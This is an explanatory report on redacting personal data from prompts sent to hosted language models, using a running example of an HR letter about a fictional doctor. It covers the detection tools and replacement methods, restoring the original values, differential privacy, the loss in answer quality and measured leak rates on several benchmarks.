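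When an agent writes software, the user types little of the text sent to the model. In the activity logs that *TraceLab* (2026) analyses, an agent took about eight steps and made 11 tool calls to complete one request. Tool results, rather than new messages from the user, triggered most of those steps. A redaction tool that checked only the user's typing would therefore miss the files and database records that enter the prompt later. The researchers removed the text from the logs before releasing them, so readers cannot tell how much of that material was personal.

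One request can also reach more than one model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an experiment that captured what five coding agents send. Three of them may first pass the user's prompt to a helper model, for instance to title the session. Other companies may also receive the text. *PromptPET* (2026) cites studies in which users' interactions routinely reached third-party services, even when the model was only an intermediary and did not need the data.

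The one good measurement of chatbot memory comes from Zaman and Hoque, who examined 7,051 facts that ChatGPT had saved about 766 users. Health information appeared in 41% of these entries, about twice its share of the conversations. They also searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember this", in several languages and allowing for typing errors, and found no such request for about 95% of the entries. The search could have missed some unusually worded requests, but it is unlikely to have missed enough to change the result much.

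OpenAI has since made a general memory summary the default, and Zaman and Hoque believe that users' data exports no longer include the individual entries. If so, outsiders cannot repeat the count on the current system.

### Names and numbers, or circumstances

Redaction tools are best at finding names and numbers, but people in the donated chats mostly disclosed their personal circumstances. The most common types in InVivoGPT were locations, information about family and friends, health, business projects, and personal views and feelings, each at 11% to 13%. Karnam and colleagues describe these as shares of all turns, but the five types add up to almost 60% and only 22% of turns contained any personal data, so they are more likely shares of the turns that GPT-4o flagged.

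A second analysis of chats from the donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had similar results. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Among those messages, 25% were about work or education, 19% about habits and 12% about mood or personality. Personal identifiers made up 2%, and passwords and other account credentials slightly less. The figure for identifiers may be too low because the software replaced names and phone numbers when it received the donated chats.

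People who write about themselves have little reason to give their name, since their account already links them to the prompt. Even casual questions can reveal plans, travel and opinions, according to the University at Buffalo's *Your AI chat may reveal more than you think* (2026), which describes a study of nearly 250,000 real queries. Replacing names in such prompts therefore does little to protect the user's privacy.

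Direct identifiers matter more when the text is about someone other than the user. A payroll file, a customer list or a letter about a colleague contains names because the task is about those people, and they usually have no account that links them to the prompt. Deleting the names from a payroll file removes the most obvious link between a salary and a person. Deleting the name does less for a letter like the one about Dr Calloway, because her job and town still identify her.

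## How redaction works and what it does to the model's answer

Redaction software finds the personal data in a prompt and replaces it. Finding the data in a short text can take less than a twentieth of a second on an ordinary computer. The replacement matters more for the model's answer. A model can write a good letter to "[PERSON_1]", but if an address has been replaced with "[ADDRESS_1]", it cannot name the nearest pharmacy.

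### How software finds personal data

The oldest method is to search for text with a fixed format. A pattern (called a regular expression, or regex) for British phone numbers might look for a 0 followed by ten more digits, with or without spaces. It would catch the number in the officer's letter. Patterns can also include nearby words. Yashwant and colleagues wrote one that replaces a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so that a résumé keeps the years of each job. That pattern would have missed Dr Calloway's birth date, because the officer wrote "born 14 March 1979".

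Tracking codes and serial numbers can look like card numbers, so some redaction tools also test the digits arithmetically. Real card numbers pass the Luhn check, which doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and tests whether the digits then add up to a multiple of 10. The check for American bank routing numbers multiplies the nine digits by 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 1, 3, 7 and 1 in turn and tests whether the results add up to a multiple of 10. *SurrogateShield* applies both checks and ignores numbers that fail. A random nine-digit number still has about a one in ten chance of passing the routing number check.

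Patterns work well for data whose format an organisation knows in advance. The tool in *LLM-Redactor* missed about 80% of the employee numbers in its test data until the developers added one pattern for them, after which it missed none. Names have no such format. A rule that matched any two capitalised words would catch "Ruth Calloway", but it would also remove job titles, companies and towns.

Most tools find names with named-entity recognition (NER). An NER model learns from text in which the names of people, places and organisations are already marked. It then labels names in new text based on each word's spelling and the words around it. The free software library spaCy includes such models, and Presidio, Microsoft's free redaction tool, runs spaCy alongside its own patterns. The patterns in *SurrogateShield* alone found 49% of the personal values in 1,060 invented queries, and adding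 spaCy raised this to 95%.

NER models can mistake ordinary words for names. spaCy took the "jack" in "pallet jack", a warehouse tool, for a person, and Yashwant and colleagues had to add a list of words that their software should never treat as names. A general NER model also has no label that distinguishes patients from presidents.

A token classifier built for privacy is meant to make that distinction. It labels each token (a word or part of one), much as modern NER does, but its labels stand for kinds of personal data.

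Engineers can also instruct a language model to find the personal data, or to copy out the text with labels in place of that data. The instructions are easy to change. A hospital could add ward names with one sentence, whereas Privacy Filter needs further training to mark a new category. But the language model has to run on the sender's own machines, because a hosted model would receive the text that the sender wants to protect.

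Running a redaction model locally can be slow. Acharya and Shrestha (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Light-Weight Language Models for PII Masking*, trained two open models to reproduce messages with labels in place of personal data, then tried them on live chat. T5-small took 1.46 seconds per message. The much larger Mistral 7B took 15.6 seconds but handled slang and irregular grammar better. A model that reproduces text can also change it. One training run produced a version of Mistral that got stuck repeating text and wrote 42% more than it should have.

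Language models are not always better at redaction. On the 200 documents in *RedactionBench* (2026), small language models trained for redaction did worse than even smaller models from the BERT and GLiNER families, which label text without rewriting it. The most capable models, equipped with software tools, scored highest, but they are little help to a sender who can use them only by sending them the unredacted text.

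### How Privacy Filter labels a sentence

OpenAI built Privacy Filter from a small generative model, which writes text one token at a time. Its engineers replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that scores labels for every token at once. They also let the model use the words on both sides of a token. A generative model uses only the text so far, so in "Calloway, our cardiologist" it would have to label the name without the clue that follows it.

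Each layer of the model compares a token with up to 128 tokens on either side. Information can travel further through the model's eight layers, but distant clues remain a weakness. In one of OpenAI's tests, the user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. The filter found fewer of these numbers as the gap grew. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the training data contained too few such cases.

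The filter uses 33 labels for its eight categories. Each category has four labels for a token's position in a span, which is a stretch of marked text: B for the beginning, I for inside, E for the end, and S for a single token that makes up the whole span. The remaining label, O, is for tokens outside any personal data. If each word is one token, the labels for an example sentence from the model card are:

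| Ben | Morgan | lives | at | 12 | 3rd | St. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-person | E-person | O | O | B-address | I-address | E-address |

The software joins each run from B to E into one span and replaces that span with its category name. The sentence becomes "PRIVATE_PERSON lives at PRIVATE_ADDRESS".

Before this step, the model has only given each token a probability for each of the 33 labels. Picking the most likely label for each token separately can produce a sequence that makes no sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Ben" has a probability of 0.70 for B-person and 0.25 for S-person, while "Morgan" has 0.45 for B-person, 0.40 for E-person and 0.10 for S-person. The most likely labels are B and B, which would start a name twice without ending it. The rules allow B then E, which is one two-word name, and S then S, which is two one-word names. B then E has a probability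 of 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28, and S then S has 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. The best consistent choice is therefore B then E, and the full name becomes one span.

A seven-token sentence has 33⁷ possible label sequences, or about 43 billion. The Viterbi algorithm finds the highest-scoring one without listing them all. It moves through the text from left to right and, for each label the current token could have, keeps only the highest-scoring allowed sequence that ends in that label. It can discard the others with the same ending because they can't lead to a better final result. At the last token, it picks the highest-scoring remaining sequence.

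Users can adjust the scores for starting a span, continuing one or staying outside. This trades recall against precision, the share of marked text that is personal data. Suppose "Rose" in "Ask Rose about the rota" scores 0.6 for O and 0.4 for S-person. The software leaves the name in. If the user doubles the score for starting a span, S-person rises to 0.8 and the software removes the name. The same setting may also remove "Rose" from "Rose Ward", where it isn't a person's name, and the model then has less information for its answer.

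An organisation with its own definition of personal data can train the filter further. OpenAI tried this on a set of invented legal and medical questions in which only the asker's details count as personal data. Precision rose from 41% to 96% after the filter was trained on a tenth of the training examples. By that definition, the officer's letter would contain no personal data about Dr Calloway, because she is not the one asking.

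### When the application already knows the name

An HR application that drafts letters has just opened Dr Calloway's record, so it does not need a model to recognise her name. Yashwant and colleagues call such a person the known entity. Their software searches the prompt for the full name, then for each part of the name with at least two letters, ignoring case, so it would catch "CALLOWAY" in a heading and "Ruth" in the last line. It works less well for someone called Young or May, because it would also remove the ordinary words "young" and "may".

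The method does not cover other people in the text. To measure what a name-finding model adds, Yashwant and colleagues compared four redaction designs. They generated 100 short résumés, each with nine personal values to remove and six business terms, such as skills and employers, to keep. Each résumé also named a reference whose name had not been given to the system. All four designs searched for the known person and used at least some patterns.

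| Design | How it finds other people's names | Personal data caught | Median time per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | It has no method | 88.9% | 0.2 ms |
| Presidio | Presidio, which also looks for other personal data | 100% | 37.6 ms |
| Hybrid | Presidio, for names only | 100% | 30.2 ms |
| Fast hybrid | spaCy's NER component, without Presidio | 100% | 13.5 ms |

Regex missed the names of all 100 references but nothing else. Every design kept all the business terms. The call to the language model typically took about nine seconds, and even Presidio added less than half a percent to that, so speed is a poor reason to leave out name detection.

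The perfect scores are weak evidence about real documents because the résumés shared one layout and used only five references' names. Yashwant and colleagues expect all the designs to miss some personal data in messier text. They recommend the fast hybrid, with regex as a fallback if the NER model fails to load.

### What to put in place of the name

Once the software has found Dr Calloway's name, birth date and phone number, it can replace them in several ways. The last two methods in this table can also change the surrounding text.

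| Method | What the provider might receive |
|---|---|
| Deletion | a letter to [REDACTED] (born [REDACTED], phone [REDACTED]) |
| Numbered placeholders | a letter to [PERSON_1] (born [DATE_1], phone [PHONE_1]) |
| Realistic surrogates | a letter to Dr Helen Marsh (born 2 July 1981, phone 01632 960318) |
| Generalisation | a letter to a hospital doctor in her forties |
| Random word replacement | a note to Dr Peter Holloway (raised 9 April 1985, mobile 01865 960220) |

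Deletion works if the text mentions only one person. If the officer adds that Dr Osei is covering Dr Calloway's clinics, both names become "[REDACTED]", and the model can no longer distinguish the doctor who is ill from the one who is working.

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. On questions that require several steps of reasoning about a long passage, the model scored 0.70 out of 1 with numbered placeholders. It scored 0.58 with unnumbered labels, so every city became "[CITY]", and 0.52 when the same marker replaced every redacted item.

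Numbering helps only if the software numbers people correctly. In the scheme that Yashwant and colleagues used, "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes "[PERSON_1]" but "Andre" alone becomes "[PERSON_2]", so a model could easily take them for two people.

Redaction can also replace real values with realistic surrogates instead of placeholders. The tool in *SurrogateShield* invents realistic names and card numbers that pass the Luhn check. A reader of the prompt cannot see where the real values were, which makes them slightly harder to guess. When the developers had a language model try to recover 196 original values, it recovered three from text with placeholders and none from text with surrogates.

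The tool takes replacement names from a standard generator regardless of the rest of the prompt, so Dr Calloway could become "Dr Peter Marsh" in a letter about "her sick leave". In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) used Privacy Filter to find names, addresses and dates, then a small local language model to invent replacements that fit the context. At first they gave the model the same three examples every time, and it copied the names from them whatever the input. They fixed this by varying the examples and matching them to the script of the text.

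Generalisation replaces a detail with a broader one. Of these methods, only this one targets the phrase that identifies Dr Calloway without naming her. "The only paediatric cardiologist in Harrowmere" could become "a specialist at a small hospital". Software can't do this with a simple list of replacements, because it has to judge which details the task needs. Rewriting a whole prompt so that nobody can infer the person's identity is harder still.

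### How the real values come back

The sender's software restores the originals by searching the answer for each replacement in its table. Surrogates make this harder because the model may shorten them. If told to write to "Dr Helen Marsh", for example, it may begin "Dear Dr Marsh", which doesn't match the full surrogate. The tool in *SurrogateShield* first looks for complete surrogates. If it doesn't find one, it looks for parts of the name and then for near matches.

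The tool does not search for parts of a name that it has already restored in full, because doing so after restoring "Ashley Wise" might also change "Ashley County". However, if a letter has "Dr Helen Marsh" in the address block and "Dear Dr Marsh" below, the tool could restore the full name and leave the wrong name in the greeting. The developers saw no failed restorations in their tests. If one did happen, the officer would be less likely to notice a plausible wrong name than a stray placeholder.

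Each new message in a chat goes to the provider along with the earlier ones, so the tool stores two versions of the conversation, one with real values for the user and one with surrogates for the provider. Without the second version, the officer's request for a shorter letter would send Dr Calloway's name outside the hospital.

The table of originals is sensitive. *SurrogateShield* describes storing it in an encrypted file on the user's device. The tool in *LLM-Redactor* keeps it only in memory and discards it after each request, so if the tool crashes during a request, the original values can't be restored in the answer.

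Restoration also cannot correct a conclusion the model drew from an invented value. If the officer asks how old Dr Calloway is, a model that received the surrogate birth date will answer 45. She is 47, but "45" is not in the table, so the software does not change it. With a placeholder, the model would have to reply that it could not tell. Surrogates are therefore risky for questions that involve calculation, though they work well in text that has to read naturally.

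### Random changes and differential privacy

Every method so far depends on finding the personal data first. Another approach is to change the text at random, without deciding which parts are sensitive, and to put a mathematical limit on what the result reveals. The usual limit is differential privacy, which researchers first developed for statistics drawn from databases. For prompts they use a local version, in which the sender adds the randomness before the text leaves the device. A random procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output y:

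> Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

Here Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. Suppose M turns a surname into "Holloway". That result can be at most e^ε times as likely if the real name was Calloway as if it was Smith. When ε is 0, every name is equally likely to produce "Holloway", so a reader learns nothing about the real one. When ε is 1, the ratio can reach 2.7, and when ε is 5, it can reach 148. A smaller ε gives more privacy but makes the text less usable.

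Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, explain how the limits for single words add up. If each word has an ε of 3, a text of n words has a total of 3n. The officer's prompt has 44 words, so its total is 132. Since e^132 is a 58-digit number, the guarantee for the whole prompt is close to meaningless.

Most methods for replacing words relax the rule further. They multiply ε by the distance in meaning between the two inputs, so that "cancer" is hard to tell from "tumour" but easy to tell from "holiday". Without this relaxation, "cancer" could be replaced with almost any word, and the prompt would lose its meaning. In a common version, the software represents each word as a list of numbers, adds random noise, and picks the word closest to the result.

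Even the relaxed methods damage the text a lot. They replace words one at a time without regard to the rest of the sentence, which introduces grammatical errors. Meisenbacher and colleagues applied one such method to posts from a mental health forum, then trained software to sort the altered posts into four groups, such as depression and anxiety. The software scored about 64%, compared with 72% on the original posts. A language model could make the altered posts readable again, but it sometimes recovered meaning that the noise should have hidden.

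Weaker noise settings keep the text readable because they change few words. *LLM-Redactor* replaces each eligible word with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 1.8% at the default ε of 4, so "Calloway" would almost always stay in the prompt. Adding this noise to ordinary redaction did little to change how much personal data reached the provider.

Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, randomly replace individual characters instead of whole words. Their software keeps each character with probability e^ε/(93 + e^ε) and otherwise swaps it for one of the 93 other printable characters. The hosted model then tries to repair the text before doing the task. It can usually recover a common word from the remaining letters and the rest of the sentence, but an unusual surname is much harder. At an ε of 5.5, each letter has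 a 72% chance of staying the same, so all eight letters of "Calloway" stay the same only about 8% of the time.

They tested this on medical records with GPT-4o mini. At that setting, the model recovered 70% of the ordinary words and 18% of the sensitive ones, and its summaries were about 80% similar in meaning to summaries of the original records. At an ε of 6, those recovery rates rose to 83% and 34%. Below 4, the model recovered almost no words of either kind.

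These figures make the method look somewhat safer than it is, because they count only exact matches. If the model restores "Stevenson" as "Stephenson", the name counts as protected. The method also has trouble with necessary details that are rare or unpredictable, such as an unusual drug name or a dose. If a 5 becomes an 8, the model may not be able to recover the 5 from the surrounding words. The sender also has no table of originals, so the officer would have to correct Dr Calloway's name by hand.

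### How much worse the answers get

Tests of answer quality give conflicting results, partly because they measure different things. *SurrogateShield* reports a clear advantage for surrogates over placeholders on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Prompts with surrogates scored 94.85% against the originals, while prompts with Presidio's placeholders scored 81.59%. But this test compared only the prompts, not the model's answers, and a sentence about "Ashley Wise" will naturally resemble one about "Sarah Mitchell" more closely than one about "[PERSON]" will. *SurrogateShield* leaves a study of answer quality for later.

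*LLM-Redactor* compared a model's answers with and without redaction. Qwen 3.5 4B, a small model, answered 50 prompts containing personal data, once as written and once with placeholders replacing the data. When the same model judged each pair of answers, it preferred the answer to the original prompt 78% of the time. A different model, judging 20 pairs, preferred it 75% of the time. The paper describes this loss in quality as modest, but the percentages do not show how much worse the other answers were. The judges may also have marked answers down just for containing placeholders, since the paper does not mention restoring the real values first.

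Redaction reduced performance very little when Saha and colleagues tested Redakto on classification tasks. In one task, they trained software to predict whether a case at the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation, then gave it cases with the names, dates, places and organisations masked, an average of 86 items per case.

| What replaced each item | Score of the best model |
|---|---|
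| Nothing (original text) | 0.86 |
| A label such as [PERSON] | 0.86 |
| A random string | 0.85 |
| XXXX | 0.84 |

Two other models lost at most 0.03. A court's decision depends far more on what happened to the applicant than on the applicant's name. In a second task, software sorted 5,541 doctors' remarks by purpose into 20 categories, and masking again had a limited effect in most conditions. But these were classifiers that choose from a fixed set of labels, so the results do not show how well a chatbot would answer a question about the same texts.

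Deußer and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks. They ran five language models on eleven standard tests, with the original questions and with numbered placeholders, and restored the real values before scoring. These are some of the results for GPT-4o mini:

| Task | Original | With placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Several steps of reasoning about a long passage | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Questions about emotions | 0.74 | 0.72 |
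| Following complex instructions | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Medical questions | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Academic and professional questions | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The model lost nothing on the reasoning task but more than half its score on the retrieval task, even though the number of replaced items was similar, averaging 67 in the reasoning passages and 79 in the retrieved documents. The number of replacements therefore does not explain the differences. The model can follow who did what in a story with only placeholders for names. In the retrieval task, it has to pick out relevant facts from several documents, and Deußer and colleagues suspect that it needs the specific names to do so. Business applications that look up company records before answering work similarly, so their developers have the most reason to test redaction before relying on it.

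Telling the model that the prompt was anonymised made no consistent difference. On a test of common misconceptions, four of the five models did better with placeholders, possibly because familiar names had triggered false associations.

Deußer and colleagues also conclude that stronger models lose more from redaction. The strongest lost 6.9 points on average and the weakest lost 2.3. But the weakest model scored zero on one test and almost zero on another before redaction, so it had fewer points to lose. All five models are now old, so the results are a better guide to which tasks are vulnerable to redaction than to how much a current model would lose.

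Some of the damage came from removing things that were not personal data. In a question about solar eclipses, the tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location labels, and the model chose the wrong answer. In a medical question, it replaced three of the four possible answers. The scores therefore overstate the damage from hiding only a patient's identity. A detector that marks too much may make answers worse without protecting anyone further.

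### Questions that need the missing facts

Redaction works well for the officer's letter because its tone and structure do not depend on Dr Calloway's name, birth date or phone number, and the software can put all three back. He would have more trouble using redaction for other requests about her.

Medical questions often depend on age, sex and the order of events. In an example from Saha and colleagues, the software mistook "54-year-old" for a date and masked it in a remark about a patient with facial pain. Losing the age does no harm if the task is to identify the purpose of the remark. A model suggesting possible causes would need the age, though "in her fifties" would usually be enough.

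Amounts and dates matter when the answer depends on comparing them. Deußer and colleagues describe a question in which the euro rises from $1.36 to $1.40. When both amounts were replaced with placeholders, the model concluded that the euro had fallen. The model would likewise fail to work out how long Dr Calloway has been away if the software replaced both dates with placeholders. Moving both dates by the same number of days would hide them and keep the interval correct.

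The answer to a legal question often depends on a place, a length of time or a sensitive fact. Suppose the officer asked whether the hospital could dismiss Dr Calloway. The prompt would need to include the country, how long she had worked at the hospital and that she had cancer, which British law treats as a disability from diagnosis. It would not need to include her name, her town or her exact specialty.

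Location questions are the hardest to redact, because the place may be both the sensitive detail and what the question is about. The tool in *SurrogateShield* tries to distinguish the two, leaving "Wyoming" in a question about the state's tax benefits but replacing it in a sentence about someone who lives there. When a user asks for restaurants or pharmacies near a street address, the tool changes the house number by two to eight, which keeps the results useful but still reveals the street to the provider.

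The tool makes an exception for prompts about sensitive subjects, including HIV, abortion and domestic violence, and replaces the whole address with an invented one. This protects people for whom exposure could be dangerous, but someone who asks for the nearest domestic violence shelter may get directions that start in another city.

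## How often redaction fails on realistic text

Free redaction tools with their usual settings miss some personal data in most long documents. In the most detailed recent test, even the best tool missed at least one piece of personal data entirely in about 60% of documents. The tools do much better on short prompts. Nearly all the tests use invented text, because researchers can rarely publish real personal data, and definitions of personal data differ between tests. One detector, Privacy Filter, scores 0.96 on one set of texts and 0.46 on another.

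### Why a high score can hide frequent leaks

Researchers usually count how many values a detector finds, but a single missed name can expose the person a document is about. Suppose a detector finds each value with probability r, and a document holds n values. If the misses are independent of each other, the chance of finding every value is rⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is:

> 1 − rⁿ

The officer's letter has three values that most detectors look for: Dr Calloway's name, her birth date and her phone number. Business documents have many more. Beskorovainyi (2026) generated British business documents for a test in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, and they contain 26 such values on average.

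| Recall | Chance of a leak with 3 values | Chance of a leak with 26 values |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14% | 74% |
| 98% | 6% | 41% |
| 99% | 3% | 23% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

The document leak rate is the share of documents in which at least one original value remains after redaction. To keep it below 2% with 26 values per document, a detector needs recall of about 99.92%, which means missing no more than one value in roughly 1,300.

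The usual summary score, F1, makes this harder to see because it gives precision (P) and recall (R) equal weight. It is calculated as 2PR/(P + R). A detector with 94% precision and 98% recall has an F1 of 0.96 and a leak rate of 41% for a 26-value document. A detector with 98% precision and 94% recall has the same F1, but its leak rate for that document is 80%.

Real misses are not fully independent. A detector with 98% recall misses 52 values in 100 documents of 26 values each. If all 52 are in two documents, perhaps because the detector can't handle their language, only 2% of the documents leak, but those two leak every value they contain.

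The leak rate can also be higher than the formula gives when misses are spread evenly across documents. In the résumé test by Yashwant and colleagues, the pattern-only design found 88.9% of the values. With nine values per résumé, the formula gives a leak rate of 65%, but the actual rate was 100% because the software missed the reference's name in every résumé.

### Privacy Filter on its maker's tests

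OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large public collection of invented texts in six languages. The filter had 98% recall and 94% precision, for an F1 of 0.96. OpenAI calculated these scores per token, so an address still counts as mostly found if the filter misses only the house number. When OpenAI counted whole values with exact boundaries, F1 was 0.926.

OpenAI also published a corrected score of 0.974, because the filter marked many real names and numbers that the collection's labels left out. A language model judged these disputed cases, and human reviewers agreed with it on all 100 they checked, but only 85% of the time on values the filter missed, so OpenAI did not correct the labels for missed values. The correction therefore raised precision but barely changed recall.

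A harder set of tests measured how much the filter depends on nearby words. OpenAI generated about 1,200 short English examples for each of three conditions: a clue before the value ("This is my home landline number: …"), a clue after it ("… is my home landline number"), and no clue.

| Type of value | Recall, clue before | Recall, clue after | Recall, no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
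| People's names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

The condition without clues is hard, since even a person might not recognise a bare string of digits as a phone number. But people do paste such strings into prompts, for example from a spreadsheet column whose heading may be hundreds of rows away. The officer's letter is an easier case, because "born" and "phone" come just before the values. The result for addresses is more worrying, because the filter missed more than half of them even with a clear label in front.

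Unusual formats also caused misses. Recall was 67% when digits were written as words, as they might be in a phone call transcript, and 63% when extra spaces broke up the value. OpenAI republished these results in an August 2026 version of the model card.

### Comparisons by outside researchers

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the filter on 32 datasets in 14 languages. Seventeen contain personal data in text such as customer support messages, financial documents and medical questions, and nearly all of that text is invented. The other 15 are general tests of finding names in news and encyclopaedia text. A value counted as found only if the filter marked its exact boundaries.

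On the PII-Masking-300k texts, the filter's F1 was 0.86, somewhat below OpenAI's figure for whole values. It was 0.60 on English customer support messages and 0.46 on medical questions. Recall on the medical questions was 82%, but precision was only 32%, partly because these questions come from the collection that labels only the asker's own details as personal data.

The filter's score varied widely by type of value. In the customer support messages, it scored 0.98 on email addresses and 0.92 on phone numbers, but 0.39 on people's names and 0.30 on postal addresses. The score on names isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 99% recall on names after a clue, because OpenAI's examples had a simple structure and a clear label, and Uppala's score also falls when the filter marks too much or gets a boundary wrong.

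*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of personal data. A language model wrote its 13,427 records in 25 languages, and they contain 51 types of personal data, including religion, trade union membership and job title. The researchers varied nine features of the text, including its length, format and density of personal data. Covering every combination would have taken almost 11 million records, so they planned for every pair of settings, such as Hindi with chat transcripts, to occur at least once. After quality checks, 98% of the pairs remained.

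Vats and colleagues ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records. Their main score counts a value as found if the detector marks any part of it and gives the right type. The table compares those scores with some of Uppala's, which require a closer match to where each value starts and ends.

| Detector | PII-Masking-300k (Uppala) | Customer support (Uppala) | Medical questions (Uppala) | REDACT (Vats and colleagues) |
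|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| GLiNER | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Large language models | 0.54 (GPT-4o) | 0.42 (GPT-4o) | 0.70 (GPT-4o) | 0.60 (GPT-4.1), 0.64 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

Privacy Filter beats Presidio in every column, so a sender choosing between the two at default settings has good reason to prefer it. Its lead over GLiNER and the large models depends on the text. The three large models do best where context matters most, but they are now old and run on a provider's servers.

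In REDACT, the detectors differed most on the information that Vats and colleagues class as highly sensitive: health, religion, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio found 7% of these values, Privacy Filter 57%, GPT-4.1 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77%. Presidio scored low mainly because its default software has no categories for many of them. Privacy Filter has no category for religion or illness either, and Vats and colleagues say much of its 57% comes from its broad labels for account numbers and similar values. An organisation that installs either tool to protect health data would still send most diagnoses.

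Presidio also found only 2% of partial values, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a social security number, while the large models found about 80%. Vats and colleagues tested obfuscated values too, but some of these were masks such as "[NAME]", and failing to detect a mask exposes no personal data. They warn that the large models may have done well on sensitive topics partly because a model wrote the test text, and models told to mention religion or illness often do so more directly than people would.

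### A test on whole documents

Most tests of detectors use single sentences or short messages. Beskorovainyi, a software developer, tested free tools on the kind of document that a lawyer, doctor or HR officer might send to a model. He wrote a program that generates contracts, certificates, business letters, HR documents and hospital discharge summaries in Russian and British English. Russian documents contain about 30 relevant values each and British ones about 26. The program adds noise, such as typos, double spaces and numbers written in words, to roughly 40% of the documents.

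He also built a redaction engine and tested it against the existing tools. To limit the conflict of interest, he published the final 1,000 documents in each language, the scoring rules and a plan for the run before he ran any tool on them, and committed to reporting the result whatever it was. A document counted as leaking if any whole value remained. A stricter count also included documents in which part of a value remained, such as a street name beside a masked postcode.

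| Tool | Russian documents with a whole value visible | UK documents with a whole value visible | UK documents with any part of a value visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| pii-guard (Russian only) | 60.8% | – | – |
| GLiNER Guard | 99.6% | 58.3% | 83.5% |
| Presidio | 87.1% | 61.1% | 100% |
| Privacy Filter | 97.0% | 81.1% | 96.8% |
| Prompt Anonymizer (English only) | – | 100% | 100% |
| Beskorovainyi's engine | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

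GLiNER Guard, the best existing tool for British documents, found 95% of identity and account numbers and 89% of names, addresses and organisations, or about 92% overall. At that rate, the formula gives a leak rate of nearly 90% for 26 values. The actual rate on the stricter count was 83.5%, so misses on these documents were close to independent.

Text length explains much of the difference from earlier tests. In a public set of short Russian texts, which averaged fewer than one relevant value each, pii-guard leaked a value in only 0.7% of them. GLiNER Guard sometimes masked a name in the body of a document but missed it in the signature, an error that a one-sentence test can't reveal.

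The existing tools might do better in an office than in this test, because some test documents contain noise and because a missed organisation counts as a leak, although a company's name is often not personal data. On documents without noise, the leak rate was 41% for pii-guard and 38% for GLiNER Guard. Privacy Filter and pii-guard have no category for organisations. If organisations don't count, the leak rate falls to 33% for Privacy Filter on British documents and 32% for pii-guard on Russian ones. Those rates are still high for a hospital that sends hundreds of documents a day.

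Beskorovainyi's engine runs pii-guard and GLiNER Guard, then adds rules rather than a new AI model. The rules verify the checksums of identity numbers, extend a partly marked address to the whole address, and mask every mention of a name that the engine has found once. On his documents, these rules cut the leak rate to almost zero.

That result is probably better evidence about his documents than about real ones. He developed the engine on six earlier sets from the same generator, analysing the errors and changing the engine after each set. The generator and the engine also share the code for valid identity numbers, so he calls the engine's perfect score on those numbers "close to circular". He chose the difficult number formats himself and built the engine to handle them. He ran the other tools with their documented settings and did not tune them to his documents.

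A set of British texts from the chip maker NVIDIA provides a partial check. The engine leaked in 0.9% of them and GLiNER Guard in 4.0%. But Beskorovainyi's generator had inserted 83% of the identity and account numbers in those texts. Of the 553 original numbers, the engine found 552 and GLiNER Guard 548. The engine did no better on names, addresses and organisations, scoring 98.3% compared with GLiNER Guard's 98.7%. So there is little independent evidence for the large improvement in the table, and none from real documents.

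He also tested whether the engine could restore the original values. Two small open models each wrote a summary and a reply letter for 190 documents in each language. In English, the engine failed to restore only one placeholder in 760 answers. In Russian, it correctly restored about 94.6% of name placeholders, short of his target of 99%, and about a quarter of the answers contained at least one wrong name. Russian names change their endings with grammar, and a component borrowed from pii-guard often produced the wrong ending, such as turning the surname Kharitonov into the plural "Kharitony".

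The models sometimes invented placeholders too. One wrote "[ORG_2]" for an organisation that the document never named, so the software had no original value to restore. An earlier version of the engine gave the same placeholder to people who shared a surname, which turned a landlord and a tenant into the same party to a contract. Beskorovainyi considers this fault worse than a leak, because the user is unlikely to notice it.

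Small scoring errors can also change results like these. A bug in his own leak checker joined words to the numbers after them, which hid some leaks. Fixing it raised GLiNER Guard's measured leak rate on the NVIDIA texts from 2.5% to 4.0%.

### Scanned pages

Employees upload a lot of personal data as PDFs, and many PDFs are scans. To redact a scan, software must read the page by optical character recognition (OCR), find the personal data in the text, and cover the right area of the image. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested 14 systems on 500 pages of real invoices, letters and emails from public archives. Each system left at least one name, contact detail or reference number unprotected on at least 96.8% of the pages that contained any. The system with the fewest misses still left about five unprotected per page where it missed any.

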